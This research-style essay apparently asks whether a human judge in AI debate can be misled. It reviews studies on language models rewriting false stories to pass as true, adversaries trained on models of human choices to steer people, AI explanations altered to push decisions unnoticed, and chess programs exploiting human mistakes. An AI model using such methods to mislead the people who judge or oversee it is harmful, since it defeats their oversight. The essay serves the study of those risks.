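Guan and Valiant say that a voice paired with the wrong mouth is not a strict counterpart of an adversarial example, since it isn't close to anything people normally meet. Their experiment is more useful as a test of how well such effects can be predicted. A simple formula used the sounds in a word to predict how badly the video would mislead listeners, with a correlation of 0.57 on words it had not learned from. For whole sentences the correlation fell to 0.33, which Guan and Valiant attribute to context, because it lets listeners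 fill in what they misheard. In the search model, with 1,000 attempts, that drop would reduce the gain from about 1.8 standard deviations to 1.1. An argument offers far more context than a sentence from a novel, so its effect may be even harder to predict from its parts.

In 2018 a recording of the word "laurel" became famous because about half of listeners heard "yanny". In *Beyond Laurel/Yanny*, Chandra, Kabaghe and Valiant (2021) looked for more recordings that people hear in two ways. They couldn't compute gradients through human listeners, so they trained a small network to compress recordings of single words and used the compressed form as a stand-in for human hearing. They then favoured recordings whose compressed form changed along an unusually winding path as they slowed the playback.

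Of the 200 recordings they sampled this way, 11 were convincing. When they slightly slowed a synthetic voice saying "claimed", 58 per cent of listeners heard "claimed" or a similar word. At 60 per cent of normal speed, only 11 per cent did, and 43 per cent heard "framed" or a similar word. Chandra and colleagues estimate that at least 2 per cent of common English words have such a recording in one of 16 synthetic voices, so 200 random picks should have included about four. Their surrogate found nearly three times as many, though it had learned nothing from human answers. Mishearing a word is not the same as accepting a bad argument, but their search worked much as Bob's would.

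### Rewritten lies

Made-up stories come closer to arguments, because whether the events happened doesn't depend on how the writer tells them. Pfründer and colleagues measured how easily people and a language model could rewrite such stories to fool a classifier. Each attacker could rewrite a story up to ten times and saw the classifier's confidence after each attempt. Llama 3.3, an openly available model that was far from the strongest of 2026, made false stories pass as true 90.6 per cent of the time, against 52.7 per cent for people. It also reached its best result in fewer attempts, 2.4 on average against 4.2.

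In the opposite direction, the language model made true stories look false only 4.2 per cent of the time, while people succeeded 52.2 per cent of the time. Pfründer and colleagues think that people made targeted use of the signs of lying, while the language model made the same generic changes whether it was meant to make a story look true or false. Those changes happen to make a text look truthful, which is what a dishonest debater needs. But the experiment tested the stories on a classifier, so the results may not carry over to people.

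Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025), in *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, tested this. They used stories from the same collection. Some people had described a recent event in their lives, and others had invented a story from a short summary of someone else's. Readers who simply judged how truthful each story was did no better than chance, so an attack had little accuracy to reduce. Readers did slightly better when the researchers told them to rate only how detailed each story was, because true stories tend to contain more detail. They rated true stories 0.30 standard deviations higher on average than false ones.

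The researchers then had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, rewrite the false stories in two ways. For one set, they told it that human readers would take detail as a sign of truth. For the other, they described a simple classifier based on which words a story contains, and listed the ten word stems that most affected its output, such as "ago" and "year".

| | Difference in readers' ratings, true minus false (standard deviations) | Classifier's accuracy |
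|---|---|---|
| False stories before rewriting | 0.30 | 64% |
| Rewritten to fool readers | −0.04 | 63% |
| Rewritten to fool the classifier | 0.36 | 51% |

Each attack worked against its own target and had almost no effect on the other target. The readers were looking for detail, so the word "ago" had little effect on them, and the classifier was counting particular words, so extra detail made little difference to it. This fits the view that an attack transfers when two systems rely on the same cues. The classifier would therefore have been a useless surrogate for these readers, but it was very crude, and a modern language model might share many more of their cues.

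The attack on readers needed no search, only a short description of how they would decide. In the terms of Ilyas and colleagues, detail was a useful cue but not a robust one. The readers may well have rated the detail accurately, but the step from detail to truth, which the researchers had supplied, failed.

"Chance level" also makes the change sound bigger than it was. On a scale from 0 to 10, readers rated the false stories aimed at them 6.93 on average and those aimed at the classifier 6.53. The advantage that the attack removed was already small, and readers had few ways to defend it. They typically read ten stories in about eleven minutes and could not question a writer or hear from anyone who disputed the story.

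## Whether errors of judgment resemble visual illusions, and what deliberation does to them

A judge in a debate would have more time than the people who rated the stories for Kleinberg and colleagues, and would also hear from an opposing debater. How much these advantages help depends on what kind of mistake a bad argument produces.

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines have the same length, but one ends in arrowheads and the other in reversed arrowheads. The line with the reversed arrowheads looks longer, even to someone who has just measured both. A mistake in arithmetic, by contrast, goes away when somebody checks the sum. If misleading arguments work like the illusion, they won't look any less convincing after deliberation, meaning slow reasoning in which a person can reread, check steps and look for objections. If they work like mistakes in arithmetic, deliberation gives a patient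 judge a good defence against them.

### Intuition as a neighbour of perception

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky spent decades cataloguing errors of judgment, guided from the start by a comparison with vision. In *A Perspective on Judgment and Choice* (2003), Kahneman places intuitive judgment between perception and reasoning. Intuition is fast, effortless, hard to control and closed to introspection, as perception is, but like reasoning it can deal with concepts and be triggered by words. If that is right, a sentence can trigger a process that works much like perception.

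"Team A beat Team B" and "Team B lost to Team A" convey the same fact, but each draws attention to a different team and so brings different thoughts to mind. Kahneman also describes an ambiguous shape that people read as a letter among letters and as a number among numbers. Someone who sees only one version doesn't notice that the shape is ambiguous. If an intuition worked this way, a misled reader would feel no doubt.

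Reasoning is supposed to catch such mistakes, but people often don't use it. Suppose that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people think at once that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Kahneman reports that 47 of 93 Princeton students and 164 of 293 at the University of Michigan gave a wrong answer, although checking it takes one addition.

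Expertise doesn't reliably help either. Kahneman and Tversky's first joint paper showed that researchers with statistical training ignored sample size in their quick judgments, even though they knew the relevant principles well. Kahneman doesn't conclude that intuition is generally bad, and cites as a counterexample the chess master who walks past a board and correctly announces mate in three.

In 1996 the psychologist Steven Sloman compared reasoning errors to illusions more directly. He noted that some errors still feel right after a person understands why they are wrong, just as the two lines still look unequal to someone who knows they are equal. Sloman took this "simultaneous contradictory belief" as evidence for two separate systems of reasoning, one working by association and the other by rules. In *How Do We Tell an Association From a Rule?* (1996), Gigerenzer and Terry Regier disputed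 that evidence and argued that Sloman had distinguished the two systems too loosely.

### What a person's knowledge can change

The philosopher Jerry Fodor drew a sharper boundary between perception and belief in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). On his account, the visual system can't use most of what a person knows, so knowing that the lines are equal can't change how they look. But anything a person knows may turn out to be relevant when they form a belief, so a fact about plants could in principle settle a dispute in astronomy.

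This openness may make a judge both correctable and open to manipulation. Alice can correct a false belief by supplying a fact or pointing out a gap, though no explanation will change how the lines look. Bob can also create a false belief by supplying a plausible reason, whereas talk alone would not make two equal lines look unequal without the arrowheads. Fodor's distinction therefore weakens the inference from images to arguments, but it doesn't make arguments safer.

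The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer challenged the comparison with visual illusions on different grounds. A researcher can check with a ruler whether two lines are equal. In *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (1991), Gigerenzer argued that many supposed errors of judgment cannot be checked against an agreed standard, because statisticians disagree about what probability means. He also argued that many of the errors disappear when researchers ask the question differently. Both arguments apply to the best-known case, a problem about a woman called Linda.

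### Linda the bank teller

Tversky and Kahneman described Linda as 31, single, outspoken and very bright, a former philosophy student who cared about discrimination and had joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Most people chose the longer description. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so

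$$P(\text{teller and feminist}) = P(\text{teller}) \times P(\text{feminist} \mid \text{teller}) \le P(\text{teller}).$$

If 5 of every 100 women like Linda are bank tellers and 4 of those 5 are feminists, Linda has a 5 per cent chance of being a bank teller and a 4 per cent chance of being a feminist bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people judge these probabilities by resemblance, and Linda sounds more like a feminist bank teller than like a bank teller.

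Gigerenzer collected the error rates for several versions of the question, including some by the psychologist Klaus Fiedler:

| Question | People | Share who favoured the longer description |
|---|---|---|
| Which is more probable? | 142 | 85% |
| Rate how probable each one is | 119 | 82% |
| The same, but "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 | 57% |
| Which would you bet on to win $10? | 60 | 56% |
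| Rank by probability (Fiedler, two experiments) | 44 and 23 | 91% and 83% |
| How many out of 100 women like Linda? (Fiedler) | 44 | 22% |
| The same, with the total varied (Fiedler) | 23 | 17% |

Some of the 85 per cent probably took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, since the error rate is much lower when the wording rules out that reading. Gigerenzer went further and denied that anyone in the upper rows had broken a rule of probability. Many statisticians hold that probability describes how often something happens in a long series, and for them one woman's job has no probability.

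The bet is hard to reconcile with that defence. Whenever the bet on the feminist bank teller wins, the bet on the bank teller wins too, so choosing the longer description is a mistake under any theory of probability. More than half of the people still chose the longer description, although the bet was hypothetical.

Gigerenzer's other argument, about rewording, has more support. When Fiedler asked for counts instead of probabilities, errors fell to about a fifth. Gigerenzer reports similar changes in other problems. In one, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test wrongly gives a positive result for 5 per cent of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, the one sick person and about 50 healthy people test positive, so someone with a positive result has about a 2 per cent chance of being ill. Only 18 per cent of 60 students and staff at Harvard Medical School gave that answer. In a later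 study, 12 per cent of 25 Stanford students gave it with the original wording, and 76 per cent of 50 did when the researchers used counts and spelled out two missing details. When students also marked the sick people and the positive tests on a grid of squares, 23 of 25 got it right.

These results don't quite show that errors of judgment differ from illusions. Rewording a question changes the stimulus, and the Müller-Lyer illusion also disappears if someone erases the arrowheads. A better test keeps the problem the same and changes only what the person knows or how long they think.

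### When nobody sees both descriptions

Kahneman and Tversky thought counts reduced the error because each person in Fiedler's version estimated both groups and could notice that one lay inside the other. When different people estimated each group, the error came back. Ralph Hertwig, who worked with Gigerenzer, replied that some people read "bank tellers and feminists" as everyone in either group, as in "we invited friends and colleagues".

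Hertwig and Kahneman agreed to settle the matter in joint experiments, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, asked separate groups of students how many of 100 people like Linda fitted one description. They tested the ordinary "and" alongside "bank tellers and are feminists", which Hertwig expected to remove the ambiguity. Twenty years later, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the test with 1,032 people online. The average estimates were:

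| Description | 2001, one extra category | 2001, no extra category | 2001, five extra categories, ranked first | 2021, no extra category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 | 9.9 |
| Bank tellers and feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 | 18.8 |
| Bank tellers and are feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 | 19.6 |

With the ordinary "and", people gave significantly higher estimates for the smaller group every time. Hertwig's wording removed the effect in only one of the four columns, but in the much larger replication of that experiment, the effect was about 0.5 standard deviations with both wordings. So counting alone doesn't remove the error. Gigerenzer did not claim that it always would, and in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* (1996) he complains that Kahneman and Tversky had attributed that claim to him.

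Participants in the same experiments were also told about James, a rebellious dropout from a bohemian family, and estimated how many people like him are Republicans, or Republicans and artists. In 2001 the error appeared in two of the three experiments. In 2021 it did not appear, and participants correctly gave slightly lower estimates for the smaller group. Someone who had learned from the Linda story how to mislead people might well have expected the James story to work too. An attacker would therefore have to test each story on people, or on a very good model of them.

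Each person in these experiments estimated only one group, so no one contradicted themselves. The contradiction appears only when someone compares the two averages. Bob could exploit this by telling the judge a detailed story about Linda and never mentioning bank tellers in general. Alice could easily reply by putting the plainer claim next to Bob's. When people saw both descriptions and were asked about counts, about four in five answered the Linda problem correctly.

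### Answering twice

Psychologists often study the effect of deliberation by asking people the same question twice. People first answer against a deadline while holding a pattern of dots or crosses in memory, which uses up the attention that deliberation needs. They then answer again with no time limit.

*Debiasing System 1* (Boissin, Caparos and colleagues, 2022) did this with problems like Linda's. In one, Emery had studied robotics and liked artificial intelligence, and 100 people had to decide whether Emery was most probably a cashier, a cashier and a computer hacker, or one of two less likely options. They had five seconds for the first answer. Two of the four options avoided the error, so random guessing would have avoided it half the time.

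Under time pressure, people avoided the error about 15 per cent of the time. With unlimited time, those who would later receive training avoided it 4.5 per cent of the time and the others 9.7 per cent. The extra time didn't help, but the small drop may not mean that reflection made things worse, because some of the hurried successes were probably lucky clicks.

Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, used questions containing a wrong word. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer two, although the story is about Noah. The trick depends on the wrong word being close in meaning to the right one, and hardly anyone falls for it if the name is Nixon. One hundred people answered 20 multiple-choice questions, half of them altered like this, and the correct response to an altered question was that it couldn't be answered in that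 form. A second experiment, with another 100 people, used a shorter deadline and a harder memory task.

| Questions | Correct under pressure | Correct with free time |
|---|---|---|
| Altered, 5-second deadline | 20.4% | 35.9% |
| Altered, 4-second deadline | 13.3% | 34.4% |
| Unaltered, 5-second deadline | 89.1% | 92.0% |

In the experiment with the 5-second deadline, deliberation corrected about one hurried mistake in five. People were wrong both times on 62.9 per cent of the altered questions and went from wrong to right on 16.7 per cent. Answering quickly first did not lock people into their initial answers, because 50 others who answered only once, without time pressure, did about as well overall.

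The Moses questions are the closest verbal match so far to a small perturbation, since one word changes and readers mostly don't notice. But they exploit the opposite weakness, because readers keep their answer when the change should alter it, whereas the network changes its answer to the perturbed bear when it shouldn't. Robust networks made the same kind of error as the readers when they kept the old label on a digit that people could see had changed.

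### Thinking about headlines

In the largest of these experiments, *Fake news, fast and slow*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) studied how people judge claims they meet in ordinary life. They tested 1,635 people recruited online, 623 of them in a preliminary study with politically neutral headlines. In the main study, each person judged whether 16 real headlines from social media, half of them true and half false, described something that had happened. One group answered twice, first within seven seconds while remembering a pattern of five dots. A comparison group answered once, with no time limit.

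After thinking, people believed fewer false headlines and about as many true ones. The researchers analysed the answers with a logistic model, in which effects multiply the odds of saying "yes". If false headlines are the baseline, as the reported pattern implies, the coefficients of −0.38 for thinking time and 0.36 for its interaction with truth give

$$e^{-0.38} \approx 0.68 \;\; \text{(false headlines)}, \qquad e^{-0.38+0.36} \approx 0.98 \;\; \text{(true headlines)}.$$

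A person who, in a hurry, would believe 30 per cent of a set of false headlines would believe about 23 per cent after reflection, a modest improvement.

Bago and colleagues designed the study to test a more pessimistic theory, that people use deliberation to defend what they already believe. Some of the evidence for it is correlational. People who are good with numbers disagree more sharply along party lines about climate change and gun control than people who are not, and in one experiment their answers depended more on whether the information suited their politics. If deliberation caused this, thinking time should have made people more accepting of headlines that favoured their own side and less accepting of the rest. Instead, they favoured their own side's headlines by about the same margin before and after reflection (the coefficient for the change was 0.004, 95 per cent confidence interval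 −0.16 to 0.17).

The result is strong evidence against the idea that deliberation generally makes people more partisan, because the experiment varied thinking time directly instead of comparing people who differ in many other ways. It doesn't rule out that some people reason themselves deeper into a mistake. On headlines that went against their politics, people who had first given a hurried answer ended up slightly worse at telling true from false than people who had answered only once. The hurried answer apparently affected the later one, though no such effect appeared on headlines that suited their side. Few participants believed false headlines, so the study may also have missed the people most at risk.

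### Good first answers and good explanations

The two-answer experiments suggest that deliberation often does less to correct intuitive answers than is usually assumed. When people ended up right about an altered Moses question, they had already been right under pressure 46 per cent of the time on average. *The smart intuitor* similarly found that people with greater cognitive capacity do better on reasoning problems mainly because their first answers are better, not because they are better at correcting bad ones.

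Intuition can also improve quickly. Boissin and colleagues gave some participants three practice problems, each followed by a short explanation of why a person can't be more likely to be both a cashier and a hacker than to be a cashier. The trained group's considered answers then improved by 58 percentage points, compared with 4 for people who did the practice without the explanations. Their hurried answers improved by 44 points, compared with 2.5. The effect lasted at least two months in follow-up tests.

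This result is evidence against the comparison with the Müller-Lyer lines, which rewording could not test because it changed the problems. Here the problems kept the same form, and knowledge changed even the answers that people gave in five seconds while remembering a pattern. Some of them may still have felt the pull that Sloman described, but it no longer determined their answers. About a third of the trained group still made the mistake, however. In a companion experiment on a different kind of problem, training did not improve answers to problems with another logical structure, so a judge trained to spot one trick may be no better at spotting a different one.

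Deliberation may help people justify an answer more than it helps them find it. Beauvais (2024) reported three experiments with about 300 people on a conference poster. In two of the three tasks, people who answered correctly were more likely to justify the answer soundly if they had deliberated. A judge who must explain a verdict or reply to an objection needs to be able to give sound reasons as well as make a good first guess.

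### When more thought makes an error worse

Quick and slow judgment may differ mainly in how much evidence they take in. In *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, Forst and Glöckner (2026) instructed 128 people online to decide either intuitively or deliberately on problems with uncertain clues. A single model, in which clues and options strengthen or weaken one another, could account for both kinds of decision. If so, the claim that the mind is a learned system throughout looks more plausible, at least for decisions like these, which are very different from following an argument.

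A simple calculation shows why this would have drawbacks as well as benefits. Suppose a judge considers one piece of evidence at a time. Each piece favours the truth by 0.2 standard deviations on average, with random noise of 1 standard deviation, and after $n$ pieces the judge picks whichever side is ahead. Without interference, the chance of a wrong verdict is $\Phi(-0.2\sqrt{n})$, where $\Phi(t)$ is again the share of a standard bell curve below $t$.

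Bob can interfere in one of two ways. He can create a false first impression worth 1 standard deviation and do nothing more, or he can tilt every piece of evidence by 0.3, so that each piece favours the false answer by 0.1 on average.

| Pieces of evidence considered | No interference | False first impression | Every piece tilted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 79% | 54% |
| 25 | 16% | 21% | 69% |
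| 100 | 2% | 3% | 84% |

A false first impression strongly affects a hasty judge but has almost no effect on a patient one. A small, constant bias has little effect at first, but makes the wrong verdict more likely the longer the judge thinks. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody has measured either effect for arguments.

The experiments contain something like both an error that further thought reduces and one that, like a visual illusion, persists. False headlines became somewhat less convincing when people had time to remember what else they knew. In another experiment, people read a description of Emery, whose interest in artificial intelligence suggested a hacker. Rereading the description didn't help. Before training, people just spent longer considering the same misleading resemblance, and the explanation they received in training gave them a different reason to consider.

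### Two kinds of time limit

Researchers have varied time in both the image experiments and the verbal ones, but the limits restricted different things, so the results should not be treated as one body of evidence. In the 2018 experiment with cats and dogs, showing each image for only 63 milliseconds cut short feedback within the visual system but left observers time to choose a button.

The fast conditions in the verbal experiments lasted four to seven seconds, roughly 60 to 110 times as long, which leaves ample time for such feedback. The deadline and the memory task remove the chance to check the answer, reread the question and look for objections. They may also remove some ordinary reading, since Bago and colleagues set their deadline at the average time that people in an earlier test needed to read a headline.

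The early report that a spider stopped looking like a snake after a long look is not evidence that people see through bad arguments when they have time, because the extra time let them see the spider properly. The later finding that small effects persist with unlimited viewing can't simply be carried over to arguments either. People choosing the more cat-like of two omelettes could deliberate as long as they liked, but there was no fact about the omelettes for them to discover.

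That makes the omelettes a better guide to verdicts a judge can't check against outside evidence than to those a judge can. If the question is whether an expedited passport takes two weeks, the judge can look for the answer, and a slight push toward the wrong one has to compete with whatever the judge finds. A judge deciding which of two policies is fairer, or which of two essays is better written, may have nothing to check beyond the texts. Dai's original worry was about human values, where this is often the case.

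Most of the verbal experiments also used ready-made questions that nobody had optimised against the participants, and gave them minutes at most to answer. Chess allows a longer comparison because the same players play both fast and slow games. An attacker could search for only the errors that survive reflection, which in the Moses experiment would be the 63 per cent of cases in which people were wrong twice.

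Dai hoped that a person would notice when intuition and reasoning conflict and slow down. Beucler and colleagues found a signal of this kind. People who fell for an altered question under pressure were 72 per cent confident on average, compared with 90 per cent when they correctly answered an ordinary one. They were also more likely to change an answer they had doubted. But the signal was weaker on the questions that fooled the most people, where those who were wrong felt surer and those who were right felt less sure.

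## Machine opponents trained on human choices

The Moses and Linda questions were ready-made. In two other lines of work, researchers and hobbyists trained a machine on records of people's choices, then used it to steer or beat other people, one in simple laboratory games and the other in chess. Neither involves an argument, but the people in them make decisions and act on reasons, unlike people asked which omelette image looks more like a cat.

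### A surrogate fitted to people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, first built a model of the people their adversary would target. They used a recurrent neural network, which keeps a few numbers as its memory of past events. After each choice a person makes, the network receives the choice and its outcome, updates its memory and predicts the next choice. The networks were tiny, with memories of 10, 8 and 3 numbers for the three tasks (*Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*). Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019) had proposed such models in *Models that learn how humans learn* and tried them on people with depression and healthy volunteers.

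They then trained a second network, the adversary, by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score to maximise. The training took hundreds of thousands of steps, so they used the fitted model instead of people. Finally, they tested the adversary on new people recruited online.

In the first task, a person chose between a left and a right square on each of 100 trials and saw either a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad one. Before each choice the adversary decided, for each square, whether it would pay. If the left square was the target, the adversary's problem was

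$$\max \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{100} \mathbf{1}(a_t = \text{left})\Big] \quad \text{subject to exactly 25 rewards on each square,}$$

where $a_t$ is the person's choice on trial $t$ and the bracketed term counts the trials on which that choice was "left". The 25 rewards do the job of a perturbation budget. Without them, the adversary could simply pay for every left choice and never for a right one.

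The researchers fitted the model to data from 484 people in an earlier study and tested the adversary on 157 others. The 157 chose the target square on 70 per cent of trials, compared with the 50 per cent one might expect from squares with equal rewards. The fitted model chose it on 76.4 per cent.

In simulations, the adversary did this by first rewarding the left square several times in a row. Once the simulated person had settled there, it used up the 25 rewards it had to place on the right square, where the person would not see them. It then rewarded the left square only occasionally, which was enough to keep the person there, and more often for a while if the person strayed. Some simulated people tended to return to the left immediately after an unrewarded try on the right. For them, the adversary placed a reward on the right square on the next trial.

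These people may not have made a mistake. Choosing left every time would have earned 25 cents, and so would choosing right every time. Every face was also accurate. The adversary controlled only which of the true outcomes a person saw, much like a debater who mentions only the favourable facts, and the person drew a reasonable conclusion from a slanted sample.

The second task had a clear wrong answer, and the adversary had a much smaller effect. People pressed the space bar when they saw a common shape, such as an orange circle, and held back when they saw a rare one, such as a blue triangle. The rare shape appeared in a tenth of the 350 trials. The adversary could only choose when it appeared, and received no information about how the person was doing. The 139 people who faced the adversary made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the rare shapes came at random. The adversary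 put more of the rare shapes late in the session, when people in the original data had made more errors, but spread them out enough that people had to stay alert until the end.

The third task was a game of trust over ten rounds. In each round, a person playing the investor received 20 units and chose how many to give to a trustee. The experimenter tripled that amount, and the trustee chose how much of it to return. One adversary, playing the trustee and trained to earn as much as possible, repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. When a person invested very little early on, it repaid up to 75 per cent of the tripled sum to encourage larger investments. Against 209 people, it earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random.

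Another adversary, trained to make the two players' totals equal, brought them closer together than the random trustee did. If a person invested 10 units, it returned about a third of the 30 it received, leaving each player with about 20. Dezfouli and colleagues included it to show that the same method can be used for cooperative goals.

### How the recipe compares with the image attack

Both attacks optimise against a surrogate model within a budget and rely on transfer to people. The image classifiers had learned to label photographs, whereas Dezfouli's networks had learned to reproduce human choices, and attacks on Dezfouli's networks seem to have transferred much better. In the two-square task, the adversary beat chance by 26.4 percentage points against its surrogate and by 20 against people, so about three quarters of its advantage transferred. For the image perturbations with a cap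 of 2, the effect on people was only about 6 per cent of the effect on a network. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, and perturbations from robust networks would narrow the gap.

A further test supports the idea that an adversary's success depends on how well it fits the learner it faces. The researchers trained another adversary against Q-learning, a standard rule that keeps a running estimate of what each option is worth. This adversary led Q-learning to choose the target option on 73.4 per cent of trials, but led the model of people to choose it on only 58.1 per cent. The adversary trained against the model of people led Q-learning to choose the target on 55.2 per cent of trials.

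In the first and third tasks, the laboratory adversary could also react to each person's choices. The fitted model tracked those choices and passed its memory to the adversary, which adjusted its next move. This makes the adversary more like a debater who watches the judge than like a perturbation, which is fixed before anyone sees it.

The method's weak point is that the surrogate learned from ordinary play but had to predict behaviour in the unusual situations the adversary created. Dezfouli and colleagues kept their networks small partly for this reason. They suggest retraining the model on each new batch of results and repeating the attack, and conjecture that the process would often settle on the behaviour the designer wants.

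Surrogates have improved a great deal since. A team led by Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz made Centaur (2025) by fine-tuning a large language model on more than ten million choices that over 60,000 people made in psychology experiments. In nearly every experiment the team used for comparison, Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than specialised psychological models did. Dezfouli's networks needed fresh data for every task, but Centaur can work from a written description of a task it was not trained on. An attacker could try it in place of the recurrent network and skip the first round of data collection. Nobody appears to have published such an attack, and it might not work well, since the recordings from monkeys showed that a model can predict ordinary responses well and still be poor at controlling them.

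Researchers have applied this method to people who receive advice from an AI system. They modelled how people combine the system's recommendation with its explanation, then altered the explanations to push people toward target decisions. People's decisions shifted as intended, and they often noticed nothing odd.

### Playing against a fallible opponent

Chess involves far longer chains of reasoning. Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source chess program that learned by playing against itself. It is far stronger than any human in an even game, so volunteers have tuned versions of it to play at odds, which means starting without a queen, a rook or a knight.

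An ordinary program plays badly at odds because it assumes that its opponent will find the best reply. Let $V(m, r)$ be the program's chance of saving the game if it plays move $m$ and the opponent answers $r$, and let $p(r \mid m)$ be the probability that a human gives that answer. The two ways of choosing a move are

$$\text{ordinary: } \max_m \min_r V(m,r), \qquad \text{at odds: } \max_m \sum_r p(r \mid m)\, V(m,r).$$

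Suppose a quiet move gives a 5 per cent chance of success whatever the opponent does, while a trap gives a 60 per cent chance if the opponent falls for it and none otherwise. An ordinary program plays the quiet move. If 30 per cent of opponents fall for the trap, however, it succeeds 18 per cent of the time, more than three times as often. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the odds programs on home computers, accordingly describes the strongest move in a lost position as the one with the best practical chances against an imperfect opponent (*I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, 2025).

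Searching more positions can make a chess program worse at odds games, in which it starts with fewer pieces than its opponent. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) measured how often Leela beat a fixed opponent when playing without its queen. Leela won 23 per cent of games when it searched 100 positions per move and 35 per cent with 800, but only 25 per cent with 20,000. The longer search found the answer to each trap, and Leela chose its moves as if the opponent would find it too.

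Joshi's remedy holds the imagined opponent's skill constant. The program searches the opponent's replies normally for a small number of visits, then keeps the proportion of visits to each reply fixed. If 7 of the first 10 visits went to the right reply and 3 to the blunder, the program chooses between them at 70 to 30 on every later visit. It can still search its own moves to any depth. With this change, Leela won 37, 58 and 82 per cent of games at the same three settings.

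The volunteers also trained Leela's network on a model of people. Kaufman reports in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that they produced 100,000 to 500,000 games for each version, typically between Leela playing without a piece and networks trained on human games. One of the developers explains in the same discussion that the two sides never swap colours, so the network learns odds play for one colour and human play for the other, and the search can look for moves that people are likely to miss. This method is close to Dezfouli's, and the human-trained networks seem to be good surrogates for people. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Kaufman (2025) found little difference between giving odds to a strong human and giving them to a human-like program of the same strength.

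### Results by handicap and thinking time

In chess, a player rated $d$ points above an opponent is expected to score a share $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$ of the points, with a draw counting as half. A 200-point lead therefore gives an expected score of about 76 per cent. Most grandmasters have ratings of 2500 or more from FIDE, the international federation. Ratings on Lichess, the free site where the odds programs play, tend to be higher than FIDE ratings.

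The Leela Chess Zero project published several sets of results in *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) and *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (2024), a post by the contributor Marcogio9. Kaufman gave others in a 2025 forum thread, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*.

| Leela plays without | Time per player | Opponent | Games | Leela's share of the points |
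|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 1 minute | Players rated over 3000 on Lichess at this speed | 446 | 81% |
| Queen (opponent without a knight) | 3 minutes + 1 second a move | Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong | 34 | 41% |
| Rook | Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 59 | 75% |
| Rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds | 17 players in Jerusalem, average rating 2166 | 31 | 71% |
| Knight | 3 minutes + 2 seconds | Fabiano Caruana, then world number two | 9 | 94% |
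| Knight | 15 minutes + 10 seconds | Grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman | 18 | 83% |
| Knight | 60 minutes + 30 seconds | Grandmaster Joel Benjamin | 8 | 44% |

Grandmasters and other titled players played more than 400 games at that handicap and speed for a $300 prize, and only Xiong made a winning score. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess, lost to Leela by 14 to 2 when it started without a knight and by 9.5 to 4.5 when it started without a rook.

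Extra time helps the human a lot. Leela usually takes a second or two per move whatever the clock allows, so only the human thinks for longer in a longer game. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* gave an early estimate of Leela's Lichess rating when it plays without a knight: above 3400 in one-minute games, about 3000 in games of three to five minutes and about 2800 in longer ones. Awonder Liang, another grandmaster, played 14 games against Leela when it was missing a knight (Leela Chess Zero, 2025). All six of Liang's losses came in the ten games at three minutes, and Liang won one and drew three of the others. Benjamin, a weaker player than Caruana, won a match with an hour on the clock.

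But human players often lost even with long time limits. The Jerusalem games in November 2025 are the best test so far, because the organisers offered prize money for wins and draws and ruled out cheating. Most players used a real board and had 90 minutes for a game that they began with an extra rook. They lost 18 of 31 games, drew 8 and won 5. The Leela Chess Zero project reports that few of the losses came from obvious blunders. Leela kept the position so complicated that the human eventually overlooked something, and after one serious error, a few more small ones were usually enough for Leela to win. On Lichess's measure of how closely a player's moves match a strong program's, no human won with less than 97 per cent accuracy, and some lost with 90 to 92 per cent.

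The same post compares the rook-odds program's performance ratings, meaning the ratings that would explain its results. It performed at 2909 in fast games against top grandmasters and at 2321 in Jerusalem. The post concludes that slow play is worth about 600 points to the human, more than the usual estimate of 500 for even games. The higher figure may be an artefact of the opponents. Leela's search assumes a strong opponent, so it often accepts early draws with weaker players, which lowers its rating against them. Against the titled players in Jerusalem it performed at 2417, a gap of about 490 points.

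Either way, increasing the time from three minutes to ninety helped people more than having Leela give up a rook instead of a knight. The post estimates that in slow games, Leela is evenly matched with a player rated about 2400 when it gives up a rook and about 2600 when it gives up a knight, a difference of 200 points.

### Why the records flatter both sides

Apart from the organised matches, these records come from people who chose to play and picked their own handicap. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a post on GreaterWrong, plots a large number of Lichess games by missing pieces, the human's rating and the time allowed. Humans did worse than its author expected from personal experience, and the author gave two reasons. The first is that people who start winning tend to stop or switch to a harder setting, while those who keep losing carry on. The second is that Leela moves quickly, which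 leads people to speed up and leave much of their time unused. One user who played more than a thousand games caused a visible spike in one chart. A commenter added that people may give up sooner because the games are unrated and Leela always accepts a rematch.

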